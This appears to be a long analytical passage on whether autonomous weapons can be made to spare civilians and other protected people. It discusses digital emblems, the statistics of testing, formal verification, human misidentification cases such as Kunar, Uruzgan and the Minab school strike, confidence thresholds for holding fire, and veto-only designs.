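Hinck and colleagues recommend authenticating emblems with digital certificates, as websites do. A trusted organisation signs each certificate electronically and can revoke a misused one, or all the certificates of an army that keeps cheating. An ordinary certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, but a simple electronic tag without its own power holds only about one kilobyte, so engineers would have to shorten the certificate to fit it on such a tag.

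Choosing the trusted organisation is harder. Hinck and colleagues favour a central, neutral authority and suggest the ICRC. D'Cunha and Vignati, who work there, insist that no international body should control or authorise individual uses of the digital emblem. As with painted red crosses, each state or other competent authority would decide who may display it. This would let medics mark or unmark themselves quickly without asking permission from abroad. But an army could also authorise a false emblem for its own command post, and the certificate would prove only who had approved the emblem, not that there were patients in the building.

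Revoking all of an army's certificates would have the same effect as distrusting all its surrenders. Cheats could no longer use the certificates as cover, but a weapon that relied on them could also no longer identify the army's real hospitals as protected, even though the law would still protect them.

Hinck and colleagues also expect a machine-readable emblem to be more tempting to misuse than a painted one. A signal that every weapon is required to act on would reliably stop an attack, whereas a pilot who sees a painted cross may still fire. Misuse would be hard to document, since people cannot see or photograph a radio signal, and a drone might turn away without transmitting the reason. Having a human operator check doubtful signals would help, but the attack would have to pause during the check, and that delay may be enough for the impostor's purposes.

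Even an emblem that nobody could fake would cover few people. In the earlier example of a district of 10,000 people, the weapon wrongly struck 99 of the 9,900 whom the law protects. Suppose 100 of those protected people are medics who carry perfect electronic emblems and are no more likely than the others to resemble targets. The emblems would prevent only about one of the 99 wrongful strikes, because the roughly 98 other victims would not be carrying one.

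A designer must not treat the absence of a signal as evidence that somebody is a target. Additional Protocol I protects medical units even if nobody has told the enemy where they are. Emblems can also attract attackers who do not respect the law, so Fainchtein and colleagues want hospitals to be able to remove a digital emblem when it seems more dangerous than useful. Some of the people who most need protection may therefore choose to be unmarked.

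### Checking signs against a list

Galliott and Scholz reply that misuse of the red cross may help attackers distinguish real medical sites from false ones. Comparing the emblems a weapon detects with the Red Cross's information about its sites can reveal any that are in unexpected places. Because the symbol is distinctive, wide-area surveillance could also detect later attempts at the same trick. In their design, the weapon calls off a strike only when a protected sign appears unexpectedly. If planners already know about a sign and have concluded that it is false, they can account for this before launch. The weapon also keeps a log for investigators to review.

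This is a strong reply for large hospitals, which are few in number and seldom move. An army that painted a red cross on an ammunition depot would risk drawing attention to it. But a mismatch with the list does not prove misuse. The list may be out of date, and medics may have opened a field hospital in a school that morning. Even when fighters misuse a civilian hospital to harm the enemy, Article 13 normally allows its protection to end only after they have ignored a warning, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. An autonomous weapon that finds a suspicious emblem should therefore report it and hold fire.

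A correct list also protects a hospital only if the attacker uses it. Hinck and colleagues point to attacks on medical facilities whose coordinates the warring parties already had, such as the 2015 American air strikes that killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Autonomous weapons could do better if they checked the list before every strike, which is simple for software when the list is stored on board.

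The Red Cross can tell an attacker where its hospitals are, but most protected people are not on any list. Nobody keeps a register of farmers in their fields or of soldiers who decided to surrender a minute ago. These people have signs such as civilian clothes or raised hands, and an attacker has no record to check whether those signs are genuine.

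## What testing can show, and the human record it is compared with

Most protected people are not on any list and do not carry an emblem, so sparing them depends on what a weapon's sensors and software can make out. An army has to test the weapon to learn beforehand how often it will fail to spare them. A short series of tests can show that the weapon usually hits its targets, but showing that it almost never strikes anyone else takes far longer, and the result is harder to trust.

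### Twenty-nine hits and 30,000 clean trials

Suppose a weapon gets through n independent trials without a single failure. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because an imperfect weapon can be lucky. The chance of that much luck is:

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)^n

Testers who want 95 per cent confidence rule out every value of p that would have made a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out is the one at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

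highest failure rate still plausible ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, testers who see no failures in 300 trials can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but not that it is below 1 in 1,000.

| What the testers want to show | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| The weapon hits more than 90% of targets | 29 |
| It wrongly strikes fewer than 1 in 10 protected people | 29 |
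| It wrongly strikes fewer than 1 in 10,000 protected people | about 30,000 |
| It misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 targets | about 30,000 |

The gap between 29 and 30,000 trials comes entirely from the standard being tested, because the arithmetic is the same for hitting targets and sparing civilians. Commanders seldom require a weapon to hit its target almost every time, but a weapon used in a town needs to spare civilians almost every time. In the earlier example of a district where one person in 100 was a target, 99 per cent precision required an error rate of about one in 11,000. To show that rate, testers would need some 33,000 trials without an error.

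One wrongful strike during the test raises the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. Good weapons will often fail the test, too. A weapon that wrongly strikes once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a wrongful strike. A weapon that hits 95 per cent of targets has about the same chance of hitting 29 in a row, but testers can easily repeat a test of 29 trials.

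### Rehearsing with people who are not at war

Testers could run 30,000 trials without firing a shot. An unarmed drone could fly over a busy market and record whom it would have struck, and it might examine that many people within days.

These would not be 30,000 independent trials, however. Everyone in the market is under the same sun, and many of them wear similar clothes and carry similar goods. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this:

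effective number of trials ≈ n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c)

Here m is the number of people examined on each flight, and c measures how strongly errors on the same flight are correlated, from 0 (errors are independent) to 1 (the system gets everyone right or everyone wrong). Suppose ten flights examine 3,000 people each, and c is only 0.01. The 30,000 people then count as about 970 independent trials. If the system makes no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate of roughly one in 320, far higher than one in 10,000. Adding flights in different places and seasons would help much more than examining more people on each flight.

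The people in the market also aren't behaving as they might in a war, when they could be loading mattresses onto a lorry, digging a shelter, or running because they have heard a drone. Testers cannot put real civilians into a battle to find out whether a weapon fires at them, so they have to rely on actors, old footage and simulation. Actors do only what somebody has thought to script, like the cadets who limped and collapsed for the British casualty-finding project. Testers can, however, use a real tank on a test range. Its crew can camouflage it and drive it through smoke, and testers can then fire a live warhead at it.

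A good result in one war also doesn't establish much about the next, where farmers may dress differently and drive other machines. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* ("AWS" stands for autonomous weapon systems), Bo (2025), a researcher in international law, points out that any accuracy rate describes a sample of data and does not necessarily indicate how the software will perform in new circumstances. Bo also argues that developers must train and test software on people it should leave alone as well as on targets, and that armies have not always done so. Many states acknowledge that it remains difficult to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting.

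The results of the 30,000 trials apply only to the software version tested, and retraining a neural network for an update can change its response to any image. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, expected traditional testing to be unsuitable for systems that adapt over time. Developers can reduce the problem by running old recordings through each new version, which takes little effort. But if they keep choosing whichever version does best on those recordings, they will gradually fit the software to them, and the recordings will become a poor guide to how it responds to unfamiliar people. Arranging another 30,000 new and varied encounters with civilians for every update is much harder than producing another 29 hits on a test range.

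### What formal verification proves

In formal verification, a program proves mathematically that software has a stated property for every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tested. For neural networks, the property is usually stability, meaning that the classification stays the same if an image changes by no more than a small amount.

A very simple classifier shows how this works. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each pixel may change by at most e, then:

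largest possible change in score = e × (sum of the sizes of all the weights)

Suppose the weights add up to 12 and e is 0.01. The score can then change by at most 0.12, so a farm lorry that scores 0.45 can reach at most 0.57. If the threshold is 0.6, no alteration within that limit, even one designed by an enemy, can make the weapon class this image as a target. A real network passes its inputs through many layers, so verification software has to calculate bounds layer by layer or search through the possible cases. Exact methods become very slow for large networks, and faster ones often fail to prove things that are true.

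A proof like this is a good defence against the tiny, coordinated pixel changes that can fool software. But it covers only images very close to the one the engineers started with. The same lorry seen from another side may differ in nearly every pixel, far beyond the limit. The proof also doesn't check whether the original classification was correct. If the network has mistaken a farmer's lorry for an armoured vehicle, the proof may show only that it would make the same mistake on nearly identical images.

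To prove that a weapon never strikes a civilian, engineers would need a formula that picks out every image of a civilian and no other images. They have such formulas for some other tasks. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used a program called Reluplex to check neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, so the researchers could define "straight ahead and approaching" precisely and check that the network did not report the way as clear in that situation.

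Nobody can define "civilian" in terms of pixels in this way. If somebody could, the weapon could use that definition directly instead of a neural network. The same is true of "tank", so in principle verification is no easier for hitting targets than for sparing civilians. In practice the lack of a proof matters less for tanks, because a commander may want no more evidence than 29 successful trials.

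### Mistakes that nobody records

When testing misses an error, combat use may be more likely to reveal it if the weapon failed to destroy a target than if it harmed a civilian. An army tries to find out whether it has destroyed a tank, because it may need to attack again. After the reported test near Bakhmut, for instance, pilots sent other drones to look for what the ten test drones had hit. An army has no comparable military need to find out whether it has killed a farmer.

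Suppose a weapon makes 100 strikes, 90 on valid targets and ten on protected people. If the army later confirms 80 per cent of the hits but learns of only 20 per cent of the wrongful strikes, it will record 72 hits and two mistakes. The weapon will appear to be wrong in less than 3 per cent of its recorded strikes, when the true error rate is 10 per cent.

Records also omit missed targets, since a drone can't report a tank it fails to detect. But a working tank tends to reveal itself by firing, and the soldiers under fire will want to know why the drone didn't detect it.

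The problem is worst with an attack drone that has no radio link, because its pictures are likely to be destroyed with it, and any surviving wreckage may be in enemy hands. Ukrainian investigators knew what the Russian drones near Zaporizhzhia could recognise because some had failed to explode. Even when pictures do reach the army that launched the weapon, an officer may record a dead civilian as a fighter because the weapon classed him as one. If engineers train the next version on that record, they teach it the same mistake. A second drone filming the strike would help, as would a last picture sent before impact, though jamming may stop both.

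### Legal reviews and American testing policy

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its own rules require legal reviews.

A reviewer who knows a weapon's error rate has no agreed limit to compare it with. Bo asks whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50 per cent or only at 70, and finds no agreement among states. In 2021 the ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues object in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a matter of degree, so any such ban needs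 a way to decide how much is enough.

They would combine the likelihood of harm with its severity, then consider how much risk the affected community is willing to accept. They also want assessors to judge the knowledge behind each estimate, such as whether the data are relevant, the assumptions valid and the experts in agreement. This helps when comparing hitting targets with sparing civilians, because the percentages alone don't show what evidence they are based on. An estimate that a weapon hits 90 per cent of tanks may come from tests on real tanks, whereas an estimate that it wrongly strikes one civilian in 10,000 may come from a simulation.

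The American directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires developers to verify the software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this for urgent military need. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also act "with appropriate care" (quoted in Mitchell Institute, 2024). The directive sets no maximum rate of wrongful strikes and requires only that they be kept to "acceptable levels".

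The update that the president ordered in June 2026 may change these rules. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, wants the new policy to define appropriate human judgment throughout an engagement rather than focus on what an operator can do after activation. That would put more weight on what commanders know about a weapon before they launch it, and therefore on the quality of its tests. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, warns that the Pentagon is moving aggressively to field modern AI in a wider range of settings than those where it used older, more limited autonomous systems. The long record of those older systems is of little help in judging how modern AI would perform in the new settings.

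### Reliable for whom, and for what?

Wood objects to giving a weapon a single reliability score. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he gives the example of a rifle that may almost never jam in a laboratory but jams slightly more often in a temperate forest, more often still in a swamp, and most often in a sandy desert. Even in the desert, a trained marine who keeps sand out of the rifle will get better results than a novice. Wood concludes that we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user.

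When a radar-homing missile hits a civilian radar, Wood calls it predictable misbehaviour and blames the user rather than the missile. He also rejects direct comparisons between the reliability of machines and of people. In his view, the fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using other weapons, because every drone depends on the crew that maintains, programs and launches it.

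This is a good reply to anyone who would condemn all autonomous weapons because of one poor test score, but it also means more testing is needed. If reliability depends on the setting, 30,000 clean trials in a desert do not establish much about performance in a forest, and testing in five settings might take 150,000. Testing with different crews would multiply the number again, unless testers can show that evidence from one combination of setting and crew carries over to another.

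Failures are also harder to notice with the drone than with the rifle. A marine knows at once that a rifle has jammed, clears it, and learns to keep the sand out. Someone who launches a drone without a radio link may never find out that it killed a farmer. A competent user can work around a weapon's known weaknesses, but not those that neither testing nor combat has revealed.

### Misidentification by people

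All this would matter less if soldiers were no better, and they certainly make mistakes. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan. Soldiers or aircrew had mistaken these civilians for the enemy, rather than harming them because they were near a legitimate target.

On May 15, 2011, American soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks near a place the enemy had attacked from before. The post had been attacked every day for a week. None of the four was wearing a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. An hour after the commander approved an attack, local police reported that it had killed one girl and wounded four. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass with metal sickles and had used their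 headscarves to carry it.

A sniper made a similar mistake in February 2010 after a roadside bomb and a firefight. He shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. The Afghan police beside the sniper then recognised the man as a local farmer.

Nine days later, in Uruzgan province, a Predator drone followed a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that their passengers could pray, and were moving away from the American troops they supposedly threatened. Specialists watching the video had reported children, but the drone's crew did not pass this on to the troops. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. Their pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles, because Afghan women often dress that way.

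The soldiers in Kunar lacked a clear view. In Uruzgan, the crucial fact was visible on the video but did not reach the people who made the decision, so better recognition alone would not have solved the problem there. In all three cases, though, someone noticed or reported the mistake on the spot or within about an hour. Nobody could count on that with a drone that has no communications link.

People also misidentify their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange markings on a convoy and correctly suspected they were panels identifying friendly vehicles. Their controller told them no friendly forces were nearby. The pilots decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. CNA found friendly fire easier to reduce than civilian casualties, partly because an army can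 fit its own forces with identification devices and track where they are.

From 2009, planners in the international force in Afghanistan began considering the risks to civilians earlier, placing snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer bombs, and studying what normal life in an area looked like before an operation. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness or increase in its own casualties. Lewis, the CNA analyst who wrote the study, calls this a win-win. If the troops had only become more reluctant to shoot, more of the enemy would have escaped. The result suggests that planners had given the troops better information and fewer decisions to make in a hurry.

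### Heller's case against the ideal soldier

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller, a professor of international law, argues that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls fear and anger. Heller believes autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than real soldiers do.

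In the legal part of his case, he agrees with Wood that recognising uniforms and surrender means identifying objects and outward behaviour, not reading minds. He applies this to false surrenders too. Fighters have used them for centuries, which suggests that they often fool people, and a machine could recognise a man reaching for a rifle as quickly as a soldier could. It could also wait longer before firing because it has no instinct for self-preservation.

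The rest of the human record comes from psychology experiments. In one set, participants had to decide very quickly whether to shoot men who were holding either guns or ordinary objects such as phones. They mistakenly shot Black men far more often than white men. The researchers found that the men's race affected how certain participants needed to be before shooting, but not how well they told guns from other objects. In software terms, participants had lowered their threshold for shooting Black men. In a similar experiment, American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. Holding a gun also made people more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

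Exhaustion worsens soldiers' decisions about whether to shoot. In a Norwegian study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another study, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to shoot when they should not.

Expectations contributed to the errors in several of Heller's real cases. In 1988, the captain of the USS *Vincennes* believed an approaching Iranian airliner was hostile, despite suggestions from the crew that it might be civilian. The ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 2021, an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of the same model in the same place, and those watching discounted signs that this was a different car.

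Heller establishes that soldiers fall well short of the ideal, but he is less convincing about machines. He cites software that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78 per cent accuracy, about as well as people, and a security product that recognised some kinds of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Those tests are not comparable with a battlefield, and even an error rate of about 5 per cent is 500 times one in 10,000. Today's software is better, but a higher score on photographs would not show how often a weapon strikes civilians such as farmers.

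### Is there a human error rate?

In a reply to Heller, Bo asks how anyone can compare the errors of machines with those of soldiers when there are no good statistics on the soldiers. She is right about this gap, and CNA's figures do not fill it. They show what share of civilian casualties came from misidentification, but not how many civilians soldiers saw and correctly left alone. Without that number, nobody can calculate soldiers' false-positive rate. The gap equally weakens Heller's prediction that machines will do better and confident claims that they will do worse.

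Bo also objects that the comparison between people and machines is artificial. People choose the training data, label the pictures and decide what counts as suspicious, so their prejudices can enter the software before it reaches a battlefield. Software in turn influences what people decide, as with the officers who spent about 20 seconds on each man Lavender had marked. She further argues that distinction and proportionality require judgement about context, and that a system can produce the correct label without exercising that judgement.

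CNA proposed comparing the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. It suggested that if the autonomous weapon's rate were lower, using it might become one of the feasible precautions that the law requires. Autonomous weapons would be easier to study this way than soldiers, because they can record every occasion on which they hold fire, while soldiers do not report every civilian they walk past.

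*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a Ranger officer's account, shows how hard it is to draw a conclusion from human mistakes. In August 2009, Ramos was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through powerful scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his troops fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, and one nearly lost his sight.

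Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting software make the decision. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground requires judgement, which he believes more data and computing power cannot supply. For example, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

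His own case is awkward for this argument, since an experienced officer used judgement and still got it wrong. Several sources agreed, which probably made the mistake harder to notice. A machine receiving the same reports might have fired too. But human judgement mattered afterwards, when Ramos heard the panicked radio call, realised what had happened and immediately took responsibility.

### The school in Minab

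On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian outlet's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the strike killed at least 123 children. The weapons, reportedly two Tomahawk cruise missiles, were not autonomous in the sense used here, because people had chosen the target.

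Blame for the strike is disputed. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review later cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, specifically the Maven targeting system, in comments to Bloomberg. In a partisan newsletter, Erfan (2026) reported this under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which went much further than the findings, where AI is one cause among several. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

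*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. That may be right, but old information can also mislead people when no software is involved. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on certifying such weapons, discusses the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The planners picked the wrong building, even though the intended target was known and could not move, which should have left little uncertainty.

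Software may have mattered more by speeding up targeting. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Even if the information about each target were 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, planners should expect about one wrong target in 1,000. Checking each site against a recent picture would reduce the risk but take time.

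The strike also shows how little an army may learn from even a widely known mistake, and a farmer killed alone in a field would get far less attention. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had sat with a military command for months and that leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by late November.

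### Whether people show the same gap

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the missiles at Minab missed the place where the planners had sent them, yet the strike failed to spare civilians. People using guided weapons can have the same trouble as a machine, because accurate guidance doesn't correct a wrong choice of target.

Shooting accurately is also physically hard for people. Heller cites an American army study in which a quarter of 2,000 soldiers hit fewer than 23 of 40 targets in simulated combat. New York police officers who returned fire between 1998 and 2006 hit their target only 18 per cent of the time. Machines can largely avoid such failures of aim, but these figures do not measure whether the shooter had correctly recognised the target.

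Soldiers may recognize and spare civilians much more reliably than the tragedies suggest. In an invented example, 10,000 soldiers each pass 20 civilians a day for a year, which makes 73 million encounters. If they wrongly shot 100 of those people, their error rate would be about one in 730,000. Testers would need about 2.2 million error-free trials to show that a weapon was at least as good. The comparison favors the soldiers, since most of the encounters would involve no doubt, and many would be easy for a weapon too. A fair test would compare soldiers and machines on the same doubtful cases, such as girls with sickles near a ridge where fighters had been the day before.

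There is reason to test autonomous weapons more than recruits, although an advocate of the weapons could fairly object that no army puts recruits through 30,000 trials before giving them rifles. A software fault is present in every drone that runs the software, while one recruit's bad habit is not automatically shared by the rest. If the software mistakes a sickle for a rifle, a thousand drones will make the same mistake at the same time, and the army may have no survivors' reports or pictures from which to find out.

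## Holding fire and limiting where the weapon is used

The best reason to think that sparing civilians is the easier task is that a weapon has to get several things right to hit a target, but may only have to hold fire to spare somebody. Even drones that might mistake a sickle for a rifle would harm nobody if they held fire whenever an identification was uncertain. The strength of this argument depends on whether the weapon can detect its own uncertainty, and on how many targets its users are willing to let escape.

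### Why doing nothing can be easier

A strike goes ahead only if every step from detection to the final check succeeds, so designers can protect people by adding checks, any one of which can stop the attack. Suppose a weapon separately checks an object's shape, heat, movement and sound, and each check passes 95 per cent of tanks and 10 per cent of tractors. If the errors are independent, then:

- the chance that a tank passes all four checks is 0.95^4, or about 81 per cent
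- the chance that a tractor passes all four is 0.1^4, or one in 10,000

A weapon that fires only when a target passes several checks misses about 14 more tanks in every 100 than a weapon that makes a single check, but it strikes only a thousandth as many tractors. This calculation doesn't hold for a bulldozer, which is heavy, hot and loud and runs on tracks like a tank, because the features that get it past one check will probably help it past the others.

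A machine can also wait longer before firing. According to *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016), Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the ethical governor, argues that robots can accept more risk than soldiers to be surer of a target. Soldiers at a checkpoint may have three seconds to decide whether a speeding car contains a bomb or a lost driver. A robot alone at the checkpoint could let the car reach it, because the army would at worst lose the robot.

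Holding fire is not a safe default when the machine is guarding people, because missing a real threat can be as deadly as firing at a false one. A robot at a checkpoint in front of a barracks may get the soldiers inside killed if it waits too long. An air-defence system that holds fire may let through a missile that kills civilians in a city.

### Abstention and its price

Abstention is a design in which the weapon withholds fire when it is not confident enough. Engineers describe the price of abstaining with a risk-coverage curve. In ordinary software, coverage is the share of cases in which the program commits itself to an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A weapon does the same thing whether it takes a truck for a civilian one or is merely unsure, so only its strikes need to count:

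coverage = strikes ÷ objects examined

risk = wrongful strikes ÷ all strikes

Risk in this sense is 1 minus precision. The table shows a hypothetical weapon that examines 1,000 trucks, 200 belonging to the enemy army and 800 to civilians.

| Threshold | Army trucks struck | Army trucks missed | Civilian trucks struck | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 26.0% | 31% |
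| 0.7 | 160 | 40 | 30 | 19.0% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 110 | 90 | 6 | 11.6% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 150 | 2 | 5.2% | 4% |
| 0.999 | 20 | 180 | 2 | 2.2% | 9% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 spares 50 civilian trucks and lets 20 army trucks escape, which many commanders would accept. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 spares only four more civilian trucks and lets 60 more army trucks escape. The last step spares no more civilian trucks. On a graph of risk against coverage, risk falls as coverage shrinks, levels off, and then rises, because the higher thresholds rule out correct strikes but not the weapon's worst mistakes.

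Those mistakes involve the two civilian trucks that score as high as anything else on the road. The weapon misidentifies them with high confidence, so any threshold that lets it fire at all will also let it fire on them.

Abstention works when the software's score is low in the cases where it is likely to be wrong. This can happen even with the two armed men on the hillside. If 60 per cent of the men who looked like that in the training data were fighters, well-trained software will give both the farmer and the fighter a score of about 0.6, and a threshold of 0.9 will spare them both. But if the people who labelled the pictures marked every armed man as a fighter, the farmer will score close to 1. Similarly, the software that had never seen a combine harvester misidentified it with 93 per cent confidence. Abstention therefore protects people better in the doubtful cases that designers knew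 about than in cases nobody thought of.

Sparrow objects more generally that recognising an ethical question as difficult takes as much deliberation as answering it, so if we can't trust a machine's judgement, we can't trust it to detect when its judgement is unreliable. The objection is too strong for identifying objects, because software can measure that an image is dark, or that an object covers only six pixels, without working out what the object is. It is more convincing for proportionality, because a weapon with no information about why a bridge matters can't tell that its estimate of the military advantage is out of date.

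Some designers would have the weapon contact a human operator whenever its confidence is low. Sparrow replies that this gives up two of the main military reasons for autonomy, speed and the ability to fight without a radio link, and makes the weapon semi-autonomous at most. Many armies might accept that. But this safeguard would not help the two civilian trucks, because the software's confidence about them is high and it would never contact the operator.

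### A weapon that can only call off attacks

Galliott and Scholz suggest giving the machine a smaller job. People choose the target and send it to the weapon. During the approach, software in the weapon looks for a short list of things:

- protective symbols such as the red cross
- the locations of protected sites
- signs of surrender, including beacons
- people who are out of the fight

If one of these turns up unexpectedly, the weapon abandons the attack. It cannot pick a different target or start an attack itself. Galliott and Scholz call the idea "MinAI", short for minimally-just AI, and believe it could prevent accidents such as a missile hitting a Red Cross building. Because a person selects the target, a missile with this veto is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but engineers could build the same veto into an autonomous weapon.

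Arkin's ethical governor is meant to do much more. One part of the robot proposes an attack, and the governor works out whether the laws of war and the rules of engagement, an army's own orders about when its troops may fire, permit it. To do this fully, the governor would have to assess proportionality. It uses deontic logic, a formal logic of what is forbidden, permitted or required. Galliott and Scholz class the governor as "maximally just" because a system of this kind could also identify obligatory attacks, including some that its engineers had not foreseen.

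The veto is simpler mainly because it doesn't require deciding how much a command post is worth or how many deaths would be excessive. It also turns part of the open-ended class of protected people and objects into something closer to a target profile. The red cross, for example, is designed to be distinctive, and engineers can collect thousands of pictures of it.

Failing to veto a strike also does less damage than wrongly approving one. If the software overlooks a red cross, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software, but if a governor wrongly approves an attack that no person has examined, there may be nothing left to stop it. This advantage could shrink if planners came to rely on the veto and checked less carefully themselves.

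Sparrow finds the governor inadequate for two reasons. It doesn't help the robot identify what is in front of it, so if a harvester is labeled "tank", the governor will apply the rules for tanks. He also thinks it treats ethics as a set of clear, clearly ranked rules, when philosophers still disagree about what the rules are. An army could answer that the governor only needs to follow the law, not solve ethics, and some parts of the law are lists that software can apply. But the proportionality rule prohibits "excessive" civilian harm, and people can disagree about what is excessive.

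The list of things that trigger a veto is also the weakness of Galliott and Scholz's plan. The farmer with his goats and the girls cutting grass carry no emblem, live at no registered site and are not surrendering, so nothing on the list would stop a veto-only weapon aimed at them by mistake. Galliott and Scholz write that such a weapon will not act against protected persons, but this is true only of those it can recognise. Even among the things on the list, a painted cross is fairly easy to recognise, while detecting that a motionless soldier is unconscious is as hard for veto software as for any other software.

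Designers could add more vetoes to the list, but one for "anyone who looks like a civilian" would need a general civilian recogniser, which nobody knows how to build. A cruder rule may do more good. An anti-tank weapon could hold fire whenever it detects any person outside a vehicle within range of the blast. It would not have to work out who the person was, and finding people at close range was the task ordinary detection software did best. The weapon would still fail to detect a family in a cellar, and enemy infantry could protect a tank by walking beside it.

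### What has been shown to work

Galliott and Scholz present a conceptual model supported by experiments on recognising road signs, but they do not report a trial of a weapon with a veto. They describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of its kind. A prototype can show that software can apply the constraints it is given, but the errors most likely to kill civilians happen earlier, when the sensors and recognition software supply the facts.

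The evidence that a veto is needed is better. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were killed or injured, the great majority through human error. In Yemen, the Saudi-led coalition struck hospitals that had reported their positions and displayed a red crescent, mostly in attacks arranged at short notice. An automatic check against a list takes no longer when an attack is hurried, so a veto should help most in such attacks.

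Devitt and colleagues also note that coloured markings may not show up on the infrared sensors many air forces use. A veto trained on ordinary photographs of red crosses would be of little use in a missile with a thermal seeker. They propose a network that would pass verified reports about protected sites to people and machines, but its trials, too, were still being planned.

### How limits on use change the task

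Commanders can make sparing civilians easier without touching the software, by restricting what the weapon may attack, and where and for how long.

| Limit | Why it helps | What it costs the army |
|---|---|---|
| Only objects that are military by nature | Few civilian objects resemble a tank or a warship | It cannot attack trucks, hotels or bridges that the enemy is using |
| A small area | The commander can find out what is there | Targets just outside it escape |
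| A short time | Fewer people arrive after the commander's last look | The weapon cannot wait for a hidden radar to switch on |
| No civilians present | Errors mostly hit equipment or soldiers | It cannot use the weapon in most towns |
| Few strikes per launch | A repeated fault does less harm | It needs more launches and more approvals |
| A supervisor who can intervene | Somebody may notice a mistake | It needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam |

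The effect of area and time is easy to calculate:

expected wrongful strikes = f × (civilian vehicles there at the start + arrivals per hour × hours)

Suppose the false-positive rate, f, is 1 per cent, and a weapon searches 100 square kilometres for six hours. The area contains 50 civilian vehicles at the start, and 100 more arrive every hour. The weapon examines 650 of them and strikes six or seven on average. If a weapon with the same software searches a tenth of that area for half an hour, it examines five vehicles at the start and five that arrive later, and the expected number of wrongful strikes falls to 0.1.

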